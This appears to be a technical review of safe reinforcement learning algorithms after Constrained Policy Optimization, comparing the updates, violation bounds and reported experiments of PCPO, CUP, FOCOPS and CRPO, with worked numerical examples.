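# Safe policy optimization after CPO: PCPO, FOCOPS, CRPO, CUP and P3O

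## Background: the constrained learning problem and what CPO left unsolved

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, which counts harmful events such as collisions. The agent should earn a high reward while keeping the cost under a limit, preferably during training as well as after it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CPO algorithm for this problem and presented it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to come close to satisfying the cost limit at every update. Five later algorithms, PCPO and FOCOPS (both 2020), CRPO (2021), and CUP and P3O (both 2022), address the same problem with different updates. Their papers claim fewer violations, more reward, or both. Judging those claims requires knowing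 what CPO computes, where it fails, and what counts as a violation.

### The constrained problem

At each time step, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some state (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action (a command to the motors). It receives reward for newly cleaned floor and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it pushes against furniture. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ, and π_k is the policy after k updates.

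A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the formal version of this situation. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward, and one or more costs with a limit on each. The cost return of a policy is its expected discounted total cost:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c_t is the cost at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later costs less weight. The reward return J_R(π) has the same form. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J_R(π), where a policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d and d is the cost limit. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100, so a vacuum cleaner that bumps furniture in one step out of forty has a cost return of about 2.5.

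One could instead subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, but someone would have to guess the weight. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and paid a cost for leaving a safe strip. With a weight of 1 the robot incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A limit is easier to set in advance because it requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, not how much reward would justify a given amount of harm.

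### How CPO updates the policy

CPO uses advantages. The reward advantage A_R of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state, and the cost advantage A_C is the same for cost. For the vacuum cleaner, backing away from a chair leg has a negative cost advantage and driving into it has a positive one.

The obvious way to find out whether a new policy is feasible is to run it, which is exactly what a safe learner would like to avoid. CPO therefore estimates the new cost return from data that the old policy collected. An exact identity makes this nearly possible: the difference J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) equals 1/(1−γ) times the average cost advantage, measured under π_k, of the actions that π takes in the states that π visits. The data contain the states that π_k visited, not those that π would visit. CPO uses the old states anyway, and the resulting estimate is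 called a surrogate. It is good only while the two policies behave alike, so CPO searches within a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from π_k (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most δ. The update is:

maximize E[A_R]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C]/(1−γ) ≤ d and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

Both expectations run over states from the old data and actions from the candidate policy π.

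With thousands of network parameters this problem is still too hard to solve directly. CPO replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight-line approximations around the current parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of reward and cost, c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess over the limit, and H the Fisher information matrix, which describes the curvature of the KL divergence. The problem becomes:

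maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy. A plane cuts off its unsafe side, and CPO moves as far as it can in the reward direction within the remaining region. The solution has the form x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ, where ν sets how strongly the cost gradient b counts against the reward gradient g. CPO computes ν and λ from scratch at every update. A line search then shortens the step until the sample estimates of the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are within their limits. CPO is a second-order method because its step depends on H, whereas first-order methods use only gradients.

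### What the theory guarantees

Even an exact solution of the original update, before any linearizing, can end up over the limit, because the surrogate is not the cost return. Achiam and colleagues bound the gap. Let ε_C be the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Using the old states in place of the new ones causes an error of at most 2γε_C/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies. That distance is at most √(δ/2) when the average KL divergence is at most δ. Multiplying the two gives:

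J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove the same bound for PCPO when the current policy is feasible. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, apply it to the ideal policy that FOCOPS computes before fitting a neural network to that policy. So the bound gives no reason to prefer any one of CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS over the others.

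The bound is also loose. With δ = 0.0001, the step size in the PCPO experiments, and γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is about 0.0141, and dividing by (1−γ)² = 0.0001 makes the permitted excess about 140 ε_C. If ε_C is 0.1, that is 14 cost units above the limit. CPO's experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which make the permitted excess about 5,600 ε_C, while the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. At that discount factor, a cost of at most 1 per step cannot add up to more than 200, so the bound is no tighter than this maximum unless ε_C is below roughly 0.035.

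ε_C shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, since the average cost advantage of a policy's own actions is zero. But ε_C is a maximum over all states, while the trust region restricts only the average change in the policy, so a large change in one rarely visited state can keep ε_C large. Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit. They did not adopt it because its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

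### Errors, curvature and updates with no solution

The practical CPO algorithm makes further approximations, and the bound does not cover the errors they add. Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error. First, CPO estimates the gradients and the current cost from a finite sample of experience. Second, its linear and quadratic approximations hold only near the current parameters. Third, it needs products with the inverse of H, a matrix with as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so a network with 4,000 parameters gives H 16 million entries. CPO avoids the full inversion by approximating these products iteratively with the conjugate gradient method, which adds computation to each update and introduces some further error.

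Achiam and colleagues knew about these errors and built in a safety margin. In most of their experiments, they added to the true cost a term equal or proportional to the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and CPO applied the limit to the sum. Their main learning curves plot this sum for every task but one. In a separate comparison, the margin generally improved adherence to the true limit, though CPO nearly met the limit without it.

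A different problem arises once the policy exceeds the cost limit. Within the trust region, a single step can lower the linearized cost by at most √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b). If the excess c is larger than that, no policy in the trust region satisfies the linearized constraint, so the update has no solution. CPO's ordinary update can therefore repair a small excess, but not a large one, such as a randomly initialized network may start with. Yang and colleagues go too far when they write that the update becomes infeasible whenever the current policy violates the constraint. Shrinking δ tightens the worst-case bound but also reduces the excess that one step can repair.

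When there is no solution, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only lowers cost:

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b

The vacuum cleaner would spend that update learning only to avoid furniture, even if this made it worse at cleaning. Yang and colleagues argue that such steps can slow progress toward a feasible policy, and Zhang and colleagues add that they waste samples. Much of the design of PCPO and FOCOPS is a response to these complaints.

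### The Lagrangian alternative and its lag

An older approach avoids the constrained subproblem altogether. It trains the policy on reward minus ν times cost, where the weight ν, called a Lagrange multiplier or dual variable, is itself learned:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C(π_k) − d))

The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under, at a speed set by the step size α. Methods that enforce the limit without learning such a multiplier are called primal methods. CPO is primal in this sense because, although it solves for a multiplier inside each update, it does not carry that multiplier over to the next.

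The weakness of the rule is delay. Suppose that a weight of 1 would hold the vacuum cleaner at its limit, that ν starts at 0 with α = 0.01, and that the cost return is 5 above the limit. Each update adds 0.05, so if the excess persists, the penalty takes twenty updates to become strong enough. When the cost has dropped back to the limit, ν stops rising but is at its peak, so it keeps pushing the cost down. The policy becomes overcautious, ν falls, and the cost climbs again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, and in an oscillating system such a sum lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle. They add terms that respond to the present violation and to its rate of change. They also note that the existing convergence proofs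 require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may break the limit before training reaches a safe one.

Achiam and colleagues saw the lag in their own comparison. The four-legged robot with a learned multiplier stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. On simpler tasks they tried starting ν at 1,000, which kept the cost down but could sacrifice much of the reward. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) still names "dual-lag" as the main defect of methods with a learned multiplier, and proposes another correction for it.

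On harder tasks, CPO violated the limit more than a multiplier method did, even though it has no such lag. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran both approaches on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They scaled the results so that an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost scores 1. At the end of training, CPO's excess over the limit was 0.593, against 0.018 for a trust-region method with a learned multiplier. Over all of training, its cost was 0.646 against 0.265. CPO also earned more reward, 0.784 against 0.331, as one would expect of an agent that takes more risks. Ray and colleagues attribute the violations to CPO's approximation errors and note that the result contradicts the 2017 paper. However, the Safety Gym version of CPO lacked the predicted-danger margin used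 in the 2017 test.

### Three meanings of "fewer violations"

Papers in this field base claims of "fewer violations" on at least three different measurements. Cumulative cost is the total the agent incurs over all of training. Yang and colleagues plot it directly, and Ray and colleagues divide it by the number of steps and call the result the cost rate. Violation share is the fraction of training iterations in which the average cost exceeded the limit. Final cost is the average cost at or near the end of training.

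These measures can rank the same two runs in opposite orders. Suppose two runs last 100 iterations each, with a cost limit of 25. The first has a cost of 26 in every iteration, and the second has a cost of 100 for the first 20 iterations and 20 after that. The first has the lower cumulative cost, 2,600 against 3,600, but it exceeds the limit in every iteration and ends with an infeasible policy. The second exceeds the limit in only a fifth of its iterations and ends with a feasible policy. The violation share also depends on which iterations are counted. Belouadah and colleagues count only those after the first 30% of training, which would give the second run no violations at all. Cumulative cost, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, can be the same for a run with wild swings as for a steady one.

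Cumulative cost is the closest measure of damage done while the robot learns, and violation share is a useful supplement. Final cost indicates whether the finished policy is fit for use. Another mismatch is that the theorems concern discounted cost, whereas experiments usually report the plain sum of costs in an episode.

All three measurements normally start from averages over episodes, and the limit also applies to an average. If a vacuum cleaner touches nothing in 99 runs but pushes a table for 500 steps in the hundredth, its average cost is 5 per run, which is within a limit of 10. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and they propose also measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. Other formulations limit the probability that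 an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, or the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes. CPO and its five successors limit the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy their constraint exactly and still have individual episodes with costs far above d.

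## Projecting the policy back onto the safe set: PCPO and CUP

CPO looks for a single step that raises reward and respects the cost limit, but no such step exists when the policy is far above the limit. PCPO and CUP avoid this problem by splitting the update in two. The first step improves reward and ignores cost. The second step, a projection, moves the resulting policy to the nearest one that meets the limit. The agent never runs the intermediate policy, so ignoring cost in the first step does no harm in itself.

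### PCPO's update

For the reward step, Yang and colleagues use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an established algorithm for problems without costs:

maximize E[A_R] subject to average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

This gives the intermediate policy, π_{k+½}. The projection then solves:

minimize D(π, π_{k+½}) subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C]/(1−γ) ≤ d

D measures the distance between policies. The constraint is the same surrogate that CPO uses, but the projection always has a solution because it has no trust region. Once PCPO replaces the surrogate with a linear approximation, the safe policies are all those on one side of a plane, and there is always a point on that side nearest to the policy being projected.

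Both steps then have explicit formulas. The symbols are those of CPO's step, with c the current excess over the limit:

x½ = √(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g))·H⁻¹g

x = x½ − max(0, (c + bᵀx½)/(bᵀL⁻¹b))·L⁻¹b

c + bᵀx½ is the excess that the linear approximation predicts after the reward step. If it is negative, PCPO keeps the reward step unchanged. Otherwise, it subtracts a correction just large enough to bring the predicted excess to zero. The matrix L sets the distance that the projection minimizes. Setting L = H measures distance by KL divergence, or how differently the two policies behave. Setting L to the identity matrix gives the L2 projection, which uses the straight-line distance between the parameters. PCPO is a primal, second-order method like CPO, but it has no line search to shorten a step that is too long.

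### One update in numbers

In an example with two policy parameters, H = diag(4, 1), g = (2, 0), b = (1, 1), δ = 0.02 and the excess is c = 0.3. Within the trust region, CPO can lower the predicted cost by at most √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b) = √(0.04 × 1.25) ≈ 0.22. This is less than 0.3, so no step is feasible and CPO falls back on its recovery step.

PCPO first moves to x½ = (0.1, 0), which raises the predicted reward by 0.2 and the predicted excess to 0.4. It then subtracts either (0.4/1.25)·H⁻¹b = (0.08, 0.32) if it uses the KL projection, or (0.4/2)·b = (0.2, 0.2) if it uses the L2 projection.

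| Update | Step x | Predicted change in reward | Predicted excess left | KL divergence from π_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, recovery step | (−0.045, −0.179) | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| PCPO, KL projection | (0.02, −0.32) | +0.04 | 0 | 0.052 |
| PCPO, L2 projection | (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0 | 0.040 |

With the KL projection, PCPO removes all of the predicted violation and still gains some reward. But its update has a KL divergence of 0.052, more than twice the trust region's limit of 0.02. At that distance, the table's prediction of zero violation is less trustworthy than its prediction of 0.08 for CPO.

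If the gradients stayed the same, CPO's next update would have a feasible solution and would bring the total change to (0.024, −0.324), almost exactly where PCPO arrives in one update. In this example, PCPO's larger update avoids collecting the batch of data that CPO needs between its two updates, which would come from a policy that is over the limit. The larger update also carries a risk that the policy ends up somewhere other than predicted.

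The advantage disappears when the current policy is already feasible. PCPO with the KL projection then stays inside the trust region and meets the linearized constraint. CPO picks the step with the highest predicted reward among all steps that do both, so PCPO's predicted reward can't be higher. In the example with c = 0, PCPO's predicted gain is 0.16 and CPO's is 0.18. If PCPO does better in practice, the cause must be updates that start above the limit, or errors that the linearized problem leaves out.

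### What the theorems cover

Besides the bound that PCPO shares with CPO, Yang and colleagues prove one for a policy that is over the limit by c, a case for which they knew of no earlier result:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2(δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b)))·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

The extra term accounts for leaving the trust region. In the example it is 0.09/2.5 = 0.036, which raises the allowed KL divergence from 0.02 to 0.056, just above the actual 0.052. The permitted excess grows by a factor of about 1.7.

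This does not guarantee that the violation shrinks. With γ = 0.99, the bound in the example allows an excess of about 3,300 ε_C, so it rules out a violation larger than the original 0.3 only if ε_C is below about 0.00009. The proof also assumes a convex safe set and a small current violation, so that a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence holds. The theorem is therefore least reliable after a bad start or a sudden spike in cost, when the violation is large and recovery matters most.

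### KL or L2 projection

The two projections differ because, under H, the policy's behavior is more sensitive to the first parameter than to the second. The KL projection therefore makes most of its correction in the second parameter. The L2 projection splits the correction evenly between the two parameters, which undoes the reward step.

The two projections also converge to different points. Yang and colleagues prove that PCPO with the KL projection converges to a point where g is a positive multiple of b. There, to first order, any further gain in reward would raise the cost, which is the usual condition for a constrained optimum. With the L2 projection, PCPO converges to a point where H⁻¹g is a multiple of b. In general, some direction from that point would still raise reward without raising cost. Even so, in a two-dimensional example from the paper, the L2 projection kept improving while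 the KL projection got stuck at a stationary point.

The L2 projection has a practical advantage because its correction does not require H⁻¹b, which PCPO approximates with ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method. If H is ill-conditioned, meaning that the policy is far more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others, ten iterations can give a poor direction. On one of the traffic tasks, PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores costs. Yang and colleagues traced this to the approximation of H⁻¹b and found that twenty iterations reduced both the error and the violations.

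### PCPO's experiments

Yang and colleagues used four kinds of task. In "gather", a robot collects green apples and must limit how many red ones it picks up. "Circle" is the running task from the CPO experiments, in which the robot must stay within a safe strip. They ran both tasks with a simple point robot and with a four-legged "ant". In "grid", the agent controls traffic lights, and no light should stay red for more than seven seconds in a row. In "bottleneck", it steers a fleet of autonomous vehicles through a merge and should not hold human drivers at low speed for more than ten seconds. Both traffic tasks had a cost limit of zero. They ran each algorithm five times per task, with a trust region of δ = 0.0001.

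The abstract reports "more than 3.5 times less constraint violation" and around 15% more reward than earlier methods. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated these averages, and the results for individual tasks use other measures:

- On point circle and point gather, PCPO had 66 and 15 times less violation than CPO. These figures compare cumulative cost at equal reward, meaning the total cost that each algorithm had incurred by the time it reached the same level of reward.
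- On grid and bottleneck, PCPO had 85.15% and 5.42 times less violation than CPO. Taken literally, these are reductions to about a seventh and a fifth. They accompany learning curves of the cost at each update, but the paper does not specify whether they describe the end of training or all of it.

The headline figure cannot be a plain average of equal-reward ratios, because two of the six combinations of task and robot have ratios of 66 and 15, which would make the average at least 13. The first pair of figures, based on cumulative cost, is the best evidence about violations during training, but it comes from the two easiest tasks. It also measures violation in units of cost, so 66 times less violation does not mean 66 times fewer updates above the limit.

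The choice of δ probably favored PCPO. The largest excess that CPO can repair in one update is proportional to √δ. The tests used δ = 0.0001 instead of the 0.01 used in the original CPO experiments, which makes that limit ten times smaller. PCPO's projection has no such limit. Yang and colleagues did run CPO with δ = 0.01, but to study its line search. They also left out the predicted-danger margin that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost. The tests therefore show that PCPO recovers faster than a CPO that takes very small steps. CPO might have done better with its usual settings.

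The bounds on constraint violation apply to the KL projection, but the L2 projection had the lower cumulative cost on the ant and traffic tasks. Yang and colleagues write that PCPO was the only algorithm to learn constraint-satisfying policies on all tasks, but this cannot be true of the KL variant, which failed on the grid task. The ranking reversed when they set the limit to zero and shrank the safe area in the point tasks. There the KL variant was the only one to satisfy the constraint while earning the highest reward, and the L2 variant had an unstable cost on one task and poor reward on the other. When they cut the data per update to 1% of the original amount, reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still outperformed CPO.

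### CUP: projection with a learned multiplier

PCPO still uses H and replaces the surrogates with linear approximations. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUP, which keeps the two-step structure but avoids both H and the linear approximations. CUP updates the neural network with ordinary gradient steps on the surrogates themselves, so it is a first-order method.

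On paper, CUP's reward step replaces the trust region with a penalty:

maximize E[A_R] − α_k·√(average KL(π_k‖π))

The projection finds the policy nearest to π_{k+½} whose surrogate cost, plus β_k·√(average KL(π_k‖π)), is at most d. The β_k term is a safety margin that grows as π moves away from π_k and the surrogate becomes less reliable.

Both steps use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a common way of estimating advantages from noisy data. Let V_C(s) be a learned prediction of the discounted cost still to come from state s. The one-step error is:

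e_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

It is positive when a step turns out worse than predicted. Suppose the prediction for a robot vacuum cleaner is 2, it bumps into a chair at a cost of 1, and the prediction for its new state is 1.9. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 1.881 − 2 ≈ 0.88. GAE adds later errors with shrinking weights:

Â_C = e_t + (γλ)e_{t+1} + (γλ)²e_{t+2} + …

λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the λ in CPO's step formula. With λ = 0, the estimate relies entirely on the learned prediction for everything after the first step. With λ = 1, it uses the costs that actually occurred, which removes the bias from wrong predictions but adds noise. The CUP experiments used λ = 0.95.

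The practical algorithm that Yang, Ji and colleagues describe is simpler. In their pseudocode, the reward step replaces the KL penalty with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. Their table of settings lists no clipping coefficient for CUP, so it is not certain which version produced the results. The projection drops the β_k margin and minimizes the sum of the KL divergence from π_{k+½} and ν times the surrogate cost. The weight ν is a Lagrange multiplier, updated by the usual rule and subject to the same delay.

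In CUP's experiments, ν started at 0, and at that value the projection leaves π_{k+½} unchanged, however large the violation. The step size for ν was 0.01, as in the earlier vacuum-cleaner example, which showed the same kind of delay. PCPO calculates the full correction from scratch at every update, whereas CUP adjusts the strength of its correction over many updates.

### Testing CUP's bound

The main theoretical claim for CUP is that it extends CPO's bound to advantages estimated with GAE, which earlier work had used without such an analysis. For the idealized two-step update, Yang, Ji and colleagues state:

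J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + K·β_k·√(2χ_k)·ε_C

Here χ_k is the average KL divergence between π_k and π_{k+½}, and ε_C is now based on the size of the one-step errors. The constant is:

K = γ̃·(γλ(|S|−1) + 1)/((1−γ̃)²(1−γλ)), with γ̃ = γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ)

The symbol |S| is the number of states. When λ = 0, K doesn't depend on |S| and equals CPO's constant, γ/(1−γ)², which is 9,900 for γ = 0.99. For any λ between 0 and 1, K grows in proportion to the number of states. At λ = 0.95, it exceeds 9,900 once there are 22 states, and for a floor divided into 100 × 100 cells it is about 4.7 million. A simulated robot has continuous positions and speeds, so it has infinitely many states, and the theorem gives no finite limit on the violation in any of CUP's experiments.

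The role of β_k is also suspect. The theorem gives a tighter bound for smaller β_k, and Yang, Ji and colleagues conclude that safety is guaranteed as β_k approaches zero. However, β_k is the safety margin, and setting it to zero leaves an ordinary surrogate constraint, which the CPO analysis shows has a real error. The proof multiplies the error term by β_k, but the paper's own bound on the difference between two policies does not include that factor. Using that bound directly gives a permitted excess that falls as β_k rises. The proof also assumes that the current policy is feasible, so CUP has no counterpart to PCPO's theorem about recovery.

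An earlier version of the bound, in the February 2022 preprint *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), had the number of states in the denominator, so a larger problem would have had a stronger guarantee. The preprint presented this bound as tighter than those of CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS, and as part of the reason for CUP's good results. The later paper moves the number of states to the numerator and presents the result as a generalization of CPO's bound. The case for CUP therefore depends on its experiments.

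### CUP's experiments

Yang, Ji and colleagues tested CUP on five robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten random seeds each. The cost is the robot's speed in all of these except the circle task. They also tested it on four navigation tasks from Safety Gym. The table gives CUP's average cost with the reported spread.

| Task | Cost limit | CUP's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 99.11 ± 0.93 |
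| Hopper | 83 | 79.98 ± 2.31 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 23.31 ± 0.05 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 19.91 ± 0.36 |
| Humanoid circle | 50 | 48.23 ± 0.65 |
| Safety Gym, point goal | 25 | 24.74 ± 0.91 |
| Safety Gym, point button | 25 | 26.67 ± 1.84 |
| Safety Gym, car goal | 25 | 30.81 ± 1.60 |
| Safety Gym, car button | 25 | 29.41 ± 0.40 |

CUP's average cost is 0.5% to 5% below the limit on all five MuJoCo tasks, and CUP also earned the most reward on four of them. The paper describes these final costs as averages over the last 500 iterations, though the preprint had given the same CUP figures as results "after 500 iterations".

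The Safety Gym results are weaker. CUP ends above the limit on three of the four tasks, by 7%, 18% and 23%. For point button, the paper's discussion gives CUP a reward of 21.27 "within the safety region", but the table lists a reward of 19.52 and a cost above the limit. The number of runs is also unclear, since the caption of the learning curves gives three seeds and the table's caption gives ten.

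The learning curves are the only evidence about violations during training. Yang, Ji and colleagues describe the curves in words but don't report cumulative cost or how often the cost exceeded the limit. They write that CUP's cost curve almost coincides with the limit in most cases. On humanoid circle, CUP returned to the feasible range faster than the other algorithms, so it was outside that range for part of training. A curve that settles quickly suggests a low cumulative excess. But when they varied CUP's settings, its cost fluctuated around the limit, and a cost that fluctuates this way can exceed the limit in half of the iterations or more while its average looks safe.

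## Weighting, switching and penalizing: FOCOPS, CRPO and P3O

PCPO and CUP improve reward first and correct for cost afterwards. FOCOPS, CRPO and P3O instead decide how much the cost should count while they improve the policy. One example shows how differently they do this. The cost limit is 50, γ is 0.99, and the policy has a cost return of 60 at one update and 45 at the next. With settings from their papers, the algorithms respond as follows:

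| Algorithm | Cost return of 60 | Cost return of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | Raises the weight on cost from 0 to 0.1 | Lowers the weight to 0.05 |
| CRPO | Lowers cost and ignores reward | Raises reward and ignores cost |
| P3O | Penalizes cost with a weight of 20 | Drops the penalty, unless the new policy's predicted cost passes 50 |

### FOCOPS: an ideal policy and a network fitted to it

Whereas CPO searches over the parameters of a neural network, Zhang and colleagues set the network aside at first and search over all possible policies. The reward and cost surrogates are then linear in the action probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the solution has a simple form. If π_k is feasible, the ideal policy is:

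π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s)·exp((A_R − νA_C)/λ)/Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The temperature λ sets how far the policy moves, with smaller values favoring the best actions more strongly, and ν is again the weight on cost.

Suppose a robot vacuum squeezes past a chair leg half the time and goes around it the other half. Squeezing past has A_R = 0.3 and A_C = 2, and going around has A_R = −0.3 and A_C = −2. With λ = 1.5, the value in most of the paper's experiments, the ideal policy squeezes past 60% of the time when ν = 0 and 9% of the time when ν = 1.

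The exact values of λ and ν come from a second optimization problem, which requires Z(s) and is impractical when there are many actions. FOCOPS therefore keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν by the usual multiplier rule, with a step size of 0.01 and a maximum ν of 2. The exact ν would bring the surrogate cost within the limit in the current update, but the rule only moves ν a little in that direction, so FOCOPS has the same kind of lag as CUP.

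In the shared example, ν rises to 0.1 when the cost return is 60. At that weight, the vacuum cleaner squeezes past the chair leg 53% of the time, more often than before, even though the policy is well over its limit. This happens because cost outweighs reward in this state only when ν exceeds 0.15. When the cost return drops to 45, ν is still 0.05, so FOCOPS still penalizes cost even though the policy is feasible.

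FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* by minimizing the average KL(π_θ‖π*) over states in the old data. Z(s) does not depend on the network's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. The minimization needs only ordinary gradient steps, not the matrix H. To keep the new policy near the old one, FOCOPS skips states where the policy has already moved too far and ends the update when the average KL divergence exceeds δ.

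FOCOPS has the same violation bound as CPO, but the bound applies to π* with the exact λ and ν, not to the fitted network that the agent runs. The bound also assumes that π_k is feasible, which was not true at the start of two of the paper's tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that in these experiments the rising multiplier brought the policy within the limit after some iterations, but this is not guaranteed.

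### FOCOPS earns more reward at a similar cost

The main experiments use six simulated robots that earn reward for moving but must stay within a speed limit, set at half the speed an unconstrained agent reached after a million training steps. The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Robot | Cost limit | CPO's cost | FOCOPS's cost | CPO's reward | FOCOPS's reward |
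|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 100.25 | 102.75 | 1,406 | 1,830 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 150.05 | 152.36 | 1,471 | 1,612 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 80.39 | 81.84 | 1,167 | 1,953 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 15.83 | 18.63 | 3,953 | 4,530 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 23.88 | 25.29 | 20.3 | 31.9 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 78.12 | 81.27 | 1,040 | 2,486 |

FOCOPS has a higher final cost than CPO on all six robots, but it earns between 10% and 139% more reward. Its average cost is slightly over the limit on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, by 0.2% and 3%, though both excesses are within the margin of error. CPO's average is below the limit on every robot. On two circle tasks with a limit of 50, FOCOPS ended at a cost of 49.9 both times and again earned far more reward than CPO. These results are good evidence that FOCOPS makes better use of the permitted cost, but no evidence that it violates the limit less than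 CPO does. It does compare well with TRPO plus a learned multiplier, which ended above the limit on four of the six robots.

Brief violations during training would hardly show in the learning curves, because each point averages the last 100 episodes. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and FOCOPS updates the policy every 2,048 steps, so one point can cover almost 50 updates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested finished policies on new random seeds, using the highest-reward run for each algorithm and robot that had ended within the cost limit. The chosen FOCOPS policies exceeded the limit on three of the six robots, with costs of 105.2 for Ant, 158.4 for HalfCheetah and 21.6 for Humanoid. The selection may be part of the reason, since a run close to the limit can pass because its measured cost happened to be low.

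### CRPO: reward or cost, never both

Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, do away with the weight on cost. Their algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimization, begins each update by estimating the current policy's cost return. It then follows a simple rule with a tolerance η:

- If the estimate is at most d + η, save the current policy in a set and take a step that raises reward.
- Otherwise, take a step that lowers cost.

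CRPO can use any standard algorithm, such as TRPO, to take its steps. If there are several constraints, it works on any one that the policy violates. At the end of training, it returns a policy picked at random from the saved set.

With η = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, a cost return of 60 exceeds the threshold of 50.5, so CRPO updates the policy only to reduce cost. CPO would do this only if it had no feasible step. When the cost return falls to 45, CRPO immediately returns to maximizing reward. Xu and colleagues see this as its main advantage over methods with a learned multiplier, which may limit reward for many updates after the policy has become feasible.

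The drawback is that a reward step does not restrain cost. Suppose the policy has a cost return of 49, each reward step adds 2 and each cost step removes 2. The cost return then alternates between 49 and 51, so half of the policies the agent runs are over the limit. But CRPO saves only the policies at 49, so the policy it returns is feasible.

### What CRPO's guarantee covers

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that both the reward shortfall and the excess cost of the returned policy shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Both quantities are averaged over the random choice from the saved set, and the results hold with high probability. According to the paper, this was the first proof that a primal method reaches the best feasible policy at a known rate.

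The cost half of the theorem follows almost directly from the selection. Every saved policy has an estimated cost of at most d + η, so its true cost exceeds d by at most η plus the estimation error. The harder part of the proof shows that the saved set is not empty, and that it either contains at least half of the T policies or has an average reward at least as high as that of the best feasible policy. The agent also ran the policies outside the set during training, and the theorem does not limit their cost, so its guarantee covers only the finished policy.

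The constants are also large. For a floor with 100 cells and four possible actions, γ = 0.99, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, the tolerance the theorem requires drops to 0.5 only after more than 300 billion updates. A second theorem covers policies represented by a two-layer neural network. It adds an error that shrinks roughly with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving that error takes a network about 256 times as wide.

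Xu and colleagues compare CRPO's convergence rate with a 2020 result for a primal-dual method, which uses a learned multiplier. With function approximation, such as a neural network, that method's proven violation shrank only in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of updates. At that rate, making the violation ten times smaller would take 10,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times as many at CRPO's rate. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) later proved a rate of 1/√T for the same primal-dual method, for both reward and violation, up to an error from the function approximation. The slower rate was therefore a limit of the earlier proof, and convergence rate is no longer a reason to prefer CRPO.

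### CRPO's experiments

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two small control problems, each with two constraints and ten random seeds. In Cartpole, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost for entering certain parts of the track or letting the pole tilt by more than six degrees. In Acrobot, a two-link arm swings its end up to a target height and incurs a cost for applying torque while a link swings in a prohibited direction. Both algorithms took TRPO steps, and they tuned the step size for the primal-dual method's multiplier separately for each task.

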